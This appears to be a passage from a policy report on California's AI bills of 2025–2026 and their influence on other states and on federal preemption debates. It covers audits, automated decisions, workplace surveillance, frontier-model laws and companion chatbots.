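The promised follow-up came as a pair of bills, Padilla's SB 1119 and AB 2023 by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan. As of July 2026, both would have required operators to undergo an annual independent audit under professional standards set by the attorney general, so the veto had not ended the demand for outside checks. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed several chatbot bills by 15 September. SB 1119 and AB 2023 are the most likely candidates, but it is unclear whether SB 1119 was signed or whether its audit requirement survived.

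### AB 1018 and AB 412: two bills that ran out of time

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate automated decision systems in private companies, after AB 331 and AB 2930. It covered much the same high-stakes decisions as AB 2930 had before the Senate narrowed it. This time the bill would also have required developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance, as unions and privacy groups had asked in 2024, and to publish a summary of the findings.

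The audits gave opponents a new objection. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. It recommended impact assessments instead (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Business groups had also fought AB 2930, which had impact assessments at its core.

AB 1018 reached the Senate floor in 2025 and went onto the inactive file. It was still on the Senate floor on 1 July 2026. Newsom had until 30 September to act on the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and his office's summary of that day's new laws describes no general law on automated decisions. AB 1018 therefore appears to have failed like its predecessors, most likely without a Senate vote.

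Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 would have required developers of generative AI to give copyright owners a way to find out whether their registered works were in a model's training data. A novelist cannot necessarily learn whether a developer used a particular book from the disclosures required by AB 2013, the 2024 training-data law. AB 412 was pending in the Senate Judiciary Committee at the end of 2025. The governor's September summary does not mention copyright, so this bill has probably failed as well.

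### The revivals of 2026

AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill to register AI auditors, seemed dead after Senate Appropriations held it in 2025, but it stayed on the suspense file and came off it in the summer of 2026. By then she was working with Senator Jerry McNerney, whose SB 813 would set standards for the auditors to apply. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their AI. The 2026 version dropped that protection and could take effect only if AB 1405 became law.

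Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 still requires auditors to register with the state before they can do certain kinds of work, but the deadline for the registry moved from 2027 to 2029. The 2025 text covered only audits that a state statute required, while the final text covers assessments of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law appears to require any company to undergo an audit.

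Before the signing, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) had tried to explain why California kept dropping audit requirements from bills. Earlier versions of SB 53, SB 243, AB 1064 and SB 503 had all contained one. Staff cited a letter in which the Chamber and other trade groups complained that auditors had no common standards or professional oversight, and inferred that the main obstacle was the missing framework, not a lack of interest in audits. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills that proposed such a framework, and the Chamber opposed SB 813 unless the author amended it. OpenAI supported both bills.

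The workplace bills changed more. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems and limited how employers used them. The committee passed it 9–4 on party lines, with two Democrats not voting. Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even the most innocuous tools. SB 947 of 2026 is narrower. It bars employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result and the worker must be notified afterwards. As Tobey and colleagues explain, the bill also forbids using such systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and to punish them for it. A scheduling program that never leads to discipline would not trigger the notice, which addresses much of Newsom's objection.

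Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September, along with AB 1331, the workplace surveillance bill that had been on the Senate's inactive file. He also signed AB 1883 by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, which has the same short title, "Workplace surveillance tools", as Bryan's AB 1221 of 2025. AB 1331 was originally meant to limit surveillance by public and private employers generally. The Governor of California's press release, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), mentions only one limit on surveillance, a ban on monitoring tools in workplace bathrooms. The press release may leave out parts of the statutes, but the governor would have had good reason to mention the broader limits if they had survived.

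SB 503, on bias in medical AI, probably became law on the same day. The announcement includes a law that closely matches the bill, requiring companies that make software for clinical decisions to make a reasonable effort to limit known or foreseeable bias. The bill's 2025 text also covered hospitals and others that use the tools, and required reports to the Department of Public Health, but the announcement mentions neither provision. The announcement also includes a law on likeness rights and false impersonation, two subjects of the vetoed SB 11.

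These revivals raise the success rate of the 2025 AI bills. At the end of 2025, 10 of 28 had succeeded, or 36 percent, compared with 48 percent of the 2024 AI bills. Most of that gap came from counting the 2025 bills midway through their session, when unfinished bills could still pass, whereas 2024 was the last year of its session and unfinished bills died. Adding AB 1405 and AB 1331 brings the 2025 total to 12 of 28, or 43 percent, and SB 503 would bring it to 46 percent.

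Even the later figure leaves out SB 7 and AB 1221, because their ideas became law under new bill numbers. Counting them would raise the share to at least half. But a signed bill counts fully in a success rate however much was cut from it. SB 53, for example, would have counted as one signature with or without its audits.

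## Influence on other states and on the national debate

Shared wording, lawmakers who name California as their model, or companies that follow its rules nationwide would be better evidence of California's influence than passing a law first. A state can be first without influencing anyone, because legislators elsewhere may be reacting to the same events or borrowing from the same older text.

Claims that California influenced other states often lack evidence that those states drew on its laws. In *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (Maclachlan, 2025), San Jose lawyer Michael Manoukian said other states were "clearly borrowing key principles" without adopting whole laws. He pointed to Tennessee's law against AI imitations of people's voices, and to laws in Wisconsin and Texas on AI in election ads. But he said only that these laws parallel or echo California's, which could be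 true even if each state had worked alone.

### Frontier models: New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its frontier model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025. SB 53 did not yet contain its safety rules, so the original RAISE Act can't have been based on it. (It could have drawn on SB 1047.) It was also much harsher than SB 53 became, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

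Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with the exact wording of California's law. Legislators accepted that text as the base and won back some stricter provisions, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the act in December 2025, saying it "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In her signing memo, she complained that the original bill was not specific enough. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

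New York's law shares text with California's, and New York's governor named California as her source. New York also weakened its law by following California's example, lowering the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois all use the same computing threshold to define a frontier model. They also place the heaviest duties on developers with high revenue, which California and New York define as more than $500 million. The table draws mainly on *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data policy.

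| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
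| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filings with the state on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

Illinois seems to have borrowed from both California and New York. Its reporting deadline, higher penalty and ownership filings match New York's law, while its whistleblower protection matches California's. Its audits match neither law. Illinois legislators may have taken the idea from the July 2025 version of SB 53, which still required audits, but early drafts of the RAISE Act had audits too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

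The committee had little effect on the text that New York copied from SB 53. Its July amendments limited the bill to companies with at least $100 million in revenue. New York's law also has a revenue threshold, but it uses the $500 million figure set in later negotiations in Sacramento.

### Companion chatbots

By September 2026 at least a dozen states had laws on companion chatbots, judging by a comparison of 12 of them that Tobey and colleagues cite. California was early but not first. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* notes that New York's lawmakers enacted a companion chatbot law in 2025. Their session closed in June, before California's Legislature finished SB 243 in September.

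Parts of SB 243 resemble earlier laws in other states. Since 2024, Utah has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a user asks, and to do so unprompted when they provide the services of a licensed occupation, according to *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025). SB 243 requires the disclosure whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Before Newsom signed SB 243, Illinois, Nevada and Utah had limited the use of chatbots as substitutes for mental health care. Adeel Khan, who runs an education chatbot company, mentioned those three states to Maclachlan while predicting that others would now follow California.

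Some states may have copied California's chatbot law, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for frontier model laws. Legislators in every state had heard reports of chatbots drawing teenagers into disturbing conversations, sometimes with tragic outcomes, and those reports could have led to a dozen similar laws without any copying.

California's latest chatbot law, SB 1119, gives other states more distinctive provisions to copy. Newsom signed the bill, which amends SB 243, on 10 September 2026, and WilmerHale confirms that the final version kept the independent audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, can also sue. According to Tobey and colleagues, no other state requires child safety audits of companion chatbots or limits by default how long a child can chat with one. Other parts of SB 1119 resemble laws that other states had already passed. If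 other states adopt the audits or time limits in 2027, those provisions will be easier to trace to California than a general duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial.

### Automated decisions: Colorado's act

Colorado enacted the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. It covers much the same decisions as AB 331 and AB 2930, including hiring, housing, lending and education. Bauer-Kahan had introduced AB 331 more than a year earlier, so Colorado's legislators could have drawn on that bill.

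Kohler traces the act to Connecticut instead. State Senator James Maroney convened a working group of more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states. He and a Connecticut group then worked with lawmakers from Colorado and elsewhere to draft SB 2, which served as the template for Colorado's bill. SB 2 passed the Connecticut senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. AB 331 could also have had some influence on Colorado's law despite failing in California, since members of such a large group might well have read it, but there is no known path from AB 331 to that law.

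Older privacy laws also help explain why the bills resemble each other. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software. Kohler counts at least 19 states that have adopted general privacy laws since California did so in 2018, and most of them regulate automated decisions or profiling. Those rules often require disclosure, impact assessments and a chance to opt out, which were the main elements of AB 331 and AB 2930. California may have had some influence through its privacy law, but that law predates the committee's work on these bills by five years.

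Colorado's act went further than AB 2930 in some respects. It lets a person who receives an adverse decision ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal to a human, whereas AB 2930 offered a more limited right to another process.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act despite worrying that it would burden companies and add to inconsistent state rules. Legislators postponed it in 2025, and as of early 2026 it was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. In August 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the delayed act in *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* as a warning against California's AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's third bill on the subject.

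### What California took from others

Outside frontier-model legislation, the clearest shared wording appeared first in New York and then in California. In 2025 New York required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters who look like human actors. Its law defines such a character as "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". SB 1050, which California's Legislature passed in 2026, uses the phrase "not recognizable as any identifiable natural person". California's bill also covers audio-only ads, which New York's law leaves out. Similarly, California's SB 903, on AI in psychotherapy, has the same title as a law that Illinois passed in 2025.

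Independent verification is a more disputed case. WilmerHale counts AB 1405 and SB 813 as the third state framework for auditing AI, after Connecticut's and Virginia's. But the Future of Privacy Forum explains that Virginia's SB 384 only orders a commission to study the idea, because legislators removed a licensing system from earlier versions. On that reading, only Connecticut was ahead of California.

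SB 53's computing threshold, now law in three states, originated in federal policy. Brookings notes that it mirrors the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

### Attempts at federal preemption

The first big attempt to stop state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing most rules on AI models and automated decision systems. Supporters shortened it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. R Street later wrote that the moratorium had "narrowly failed", which seems inconsistent with that vote.

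The proposal applied to every state, but its supporters often had California in mind. In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued against letting California "set the rules for AI across the country", as The Hill's *‘We have no peers’* reports. Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, saw "a very real" risk that his state would drive national AI policy. Some Democrats had similar concerns. In 2024 Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all California Democrats in Congress, were among the critics who argued that SB 1047 was too restrictive and dealt with a matter for federal lawmakers. Khanna considered SB 53 a "strong start".

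Another attempt to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, appeared to have failed by early December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 2025) on 11 December. The order could not repeal state laws, so it put pressure on states in other ways. It created a Justice Department task force to sue them, directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and threatened listed states with the loss of some federal broadband money. It also directed two federal agencies to look for ways existing federal law or a new disclosure standard could override state rules.

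The order names only Colorado's law, but at the signing Trump complained of "hostile actors" and cited California, Illinois and New York, according to IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*. California's laws also fit part of the order's description of the laws it targets. The order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and xAI makes a similar argument in its suit against AB 2013. Baker Botts lists AB 2013 and SB 53 among the laws that the order could affect. The order exempts state child safety laws from the legislation that it asks White House advisers to draft, but it doesn't stop the task force from challenging a law such as SB 243.

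In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. The framework did not itself change the law, as Morgan Lewis notes in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026).

The proposal that deals most directly with California is the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but not from regulating how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office lists AB 2013 and part of SB 942 as preempted, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft's text makes no such distinction,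 so SB 53, California's frontier law, would have lost its force either way.

But the draft would also have turned much of SB 53 into federal law. It had the same revenue threshold, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same requirement to publish a safety framework. It also used SB 53's deadlines for reporting safety incidents rather than the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, so that part most likely came from California. Lawmakers had dropped independent audits from SB 53, but the draft required them every six months.

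Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. They had narrowed its preemption after seven weeks of talks with interested groups, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

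As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals. SB 53 has been in force since January, and New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers. Despite the threat of preemption, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

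### California as "de facto regulator"

The idea that California could regulate AI for the whole country is older than the state's main AI laws. In June 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the Legislature, Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) argued that the state might achieve many of the benefits of national legislation because it had the leading companies, a huge economy and a Democratic majority that could pass bills. The article also cautioned that companies could lobby to weaken the rules or leave the California market, that courts could strike down a law that overburdened interstate commerce, and that states can't control exports of AI chips. A strong California law could even prevent a national one, as happened in 2022, when Californians in Congress helped hold up a federal privacy bill that they feared would weaken their state's protections.

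The claim that California's AI rules could become a national standard grew more common once SB 53 was close to passing. In September 2025, Andrew Lokay of Beacon Policy Advisors, a research firm, told The Hill that the rules "could serve as a potential de facto national standard" because companies might find it simpler to follow them everywhere. After Newsom signed the bill, Brookings went further, writing that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard". In April 2026, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* said companies would likely treat the state's rules as a national standard.

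The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, written after the 2025 signings, argues that all American technology companies are "de facto subject to California's laws" unless Congress intervenes. The article exaggerates what those laws do when it asserts that SB 53 lets state agencies decide whether new AI products are safe. The law sets no safety standard and mainly requires disclosure. R Street's more basic objection, which doesn't depend on that mistake, is that one state's legislature and governor should not set the pace of AI development for the whole country.

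Others doubt that California leads. Patricia Brum, a Los Angeles lawyer, told Maclachlan that Colorado was perhaps "a little bit ahead of us".

These forecasts are plausible, but none of the commentators gives an example of a company that changed its AI products nationwide because of a California law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the company already did most of what the bill required, so its conduct in other states is weak evidence of the law's effect.

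How far a California law reaches beyond the state probably depends on the kind of rule. The safety frameworks covered by SB 53 and the training data disclosures covered by AB 2013 are published online, so people in every state can read them. An employer, however, can follow SB 947's limits on automated firing in its California offices and ignore them in Texas. Chatbot rules fall in between, since a company could apply time limits only to children in California but might decide that a separate version isn't worth maintaining.

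None of these writers is referring to the Assembly Privacy Committee. Axios quotes Bauer-Kahan, as a legislator, saying that California is "stepping up on every front", but the article is mainly about an executive order in which Newsom tightened the rules for AI companies that sell to the state. R Street blames the Legislature as a whole and gives the last word to the governor, whose vetoes of SB 1047 and AB 1064 it welcomed. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the Civil Rights Council also make AI rules for the state, and the committee does not vote on those rules.
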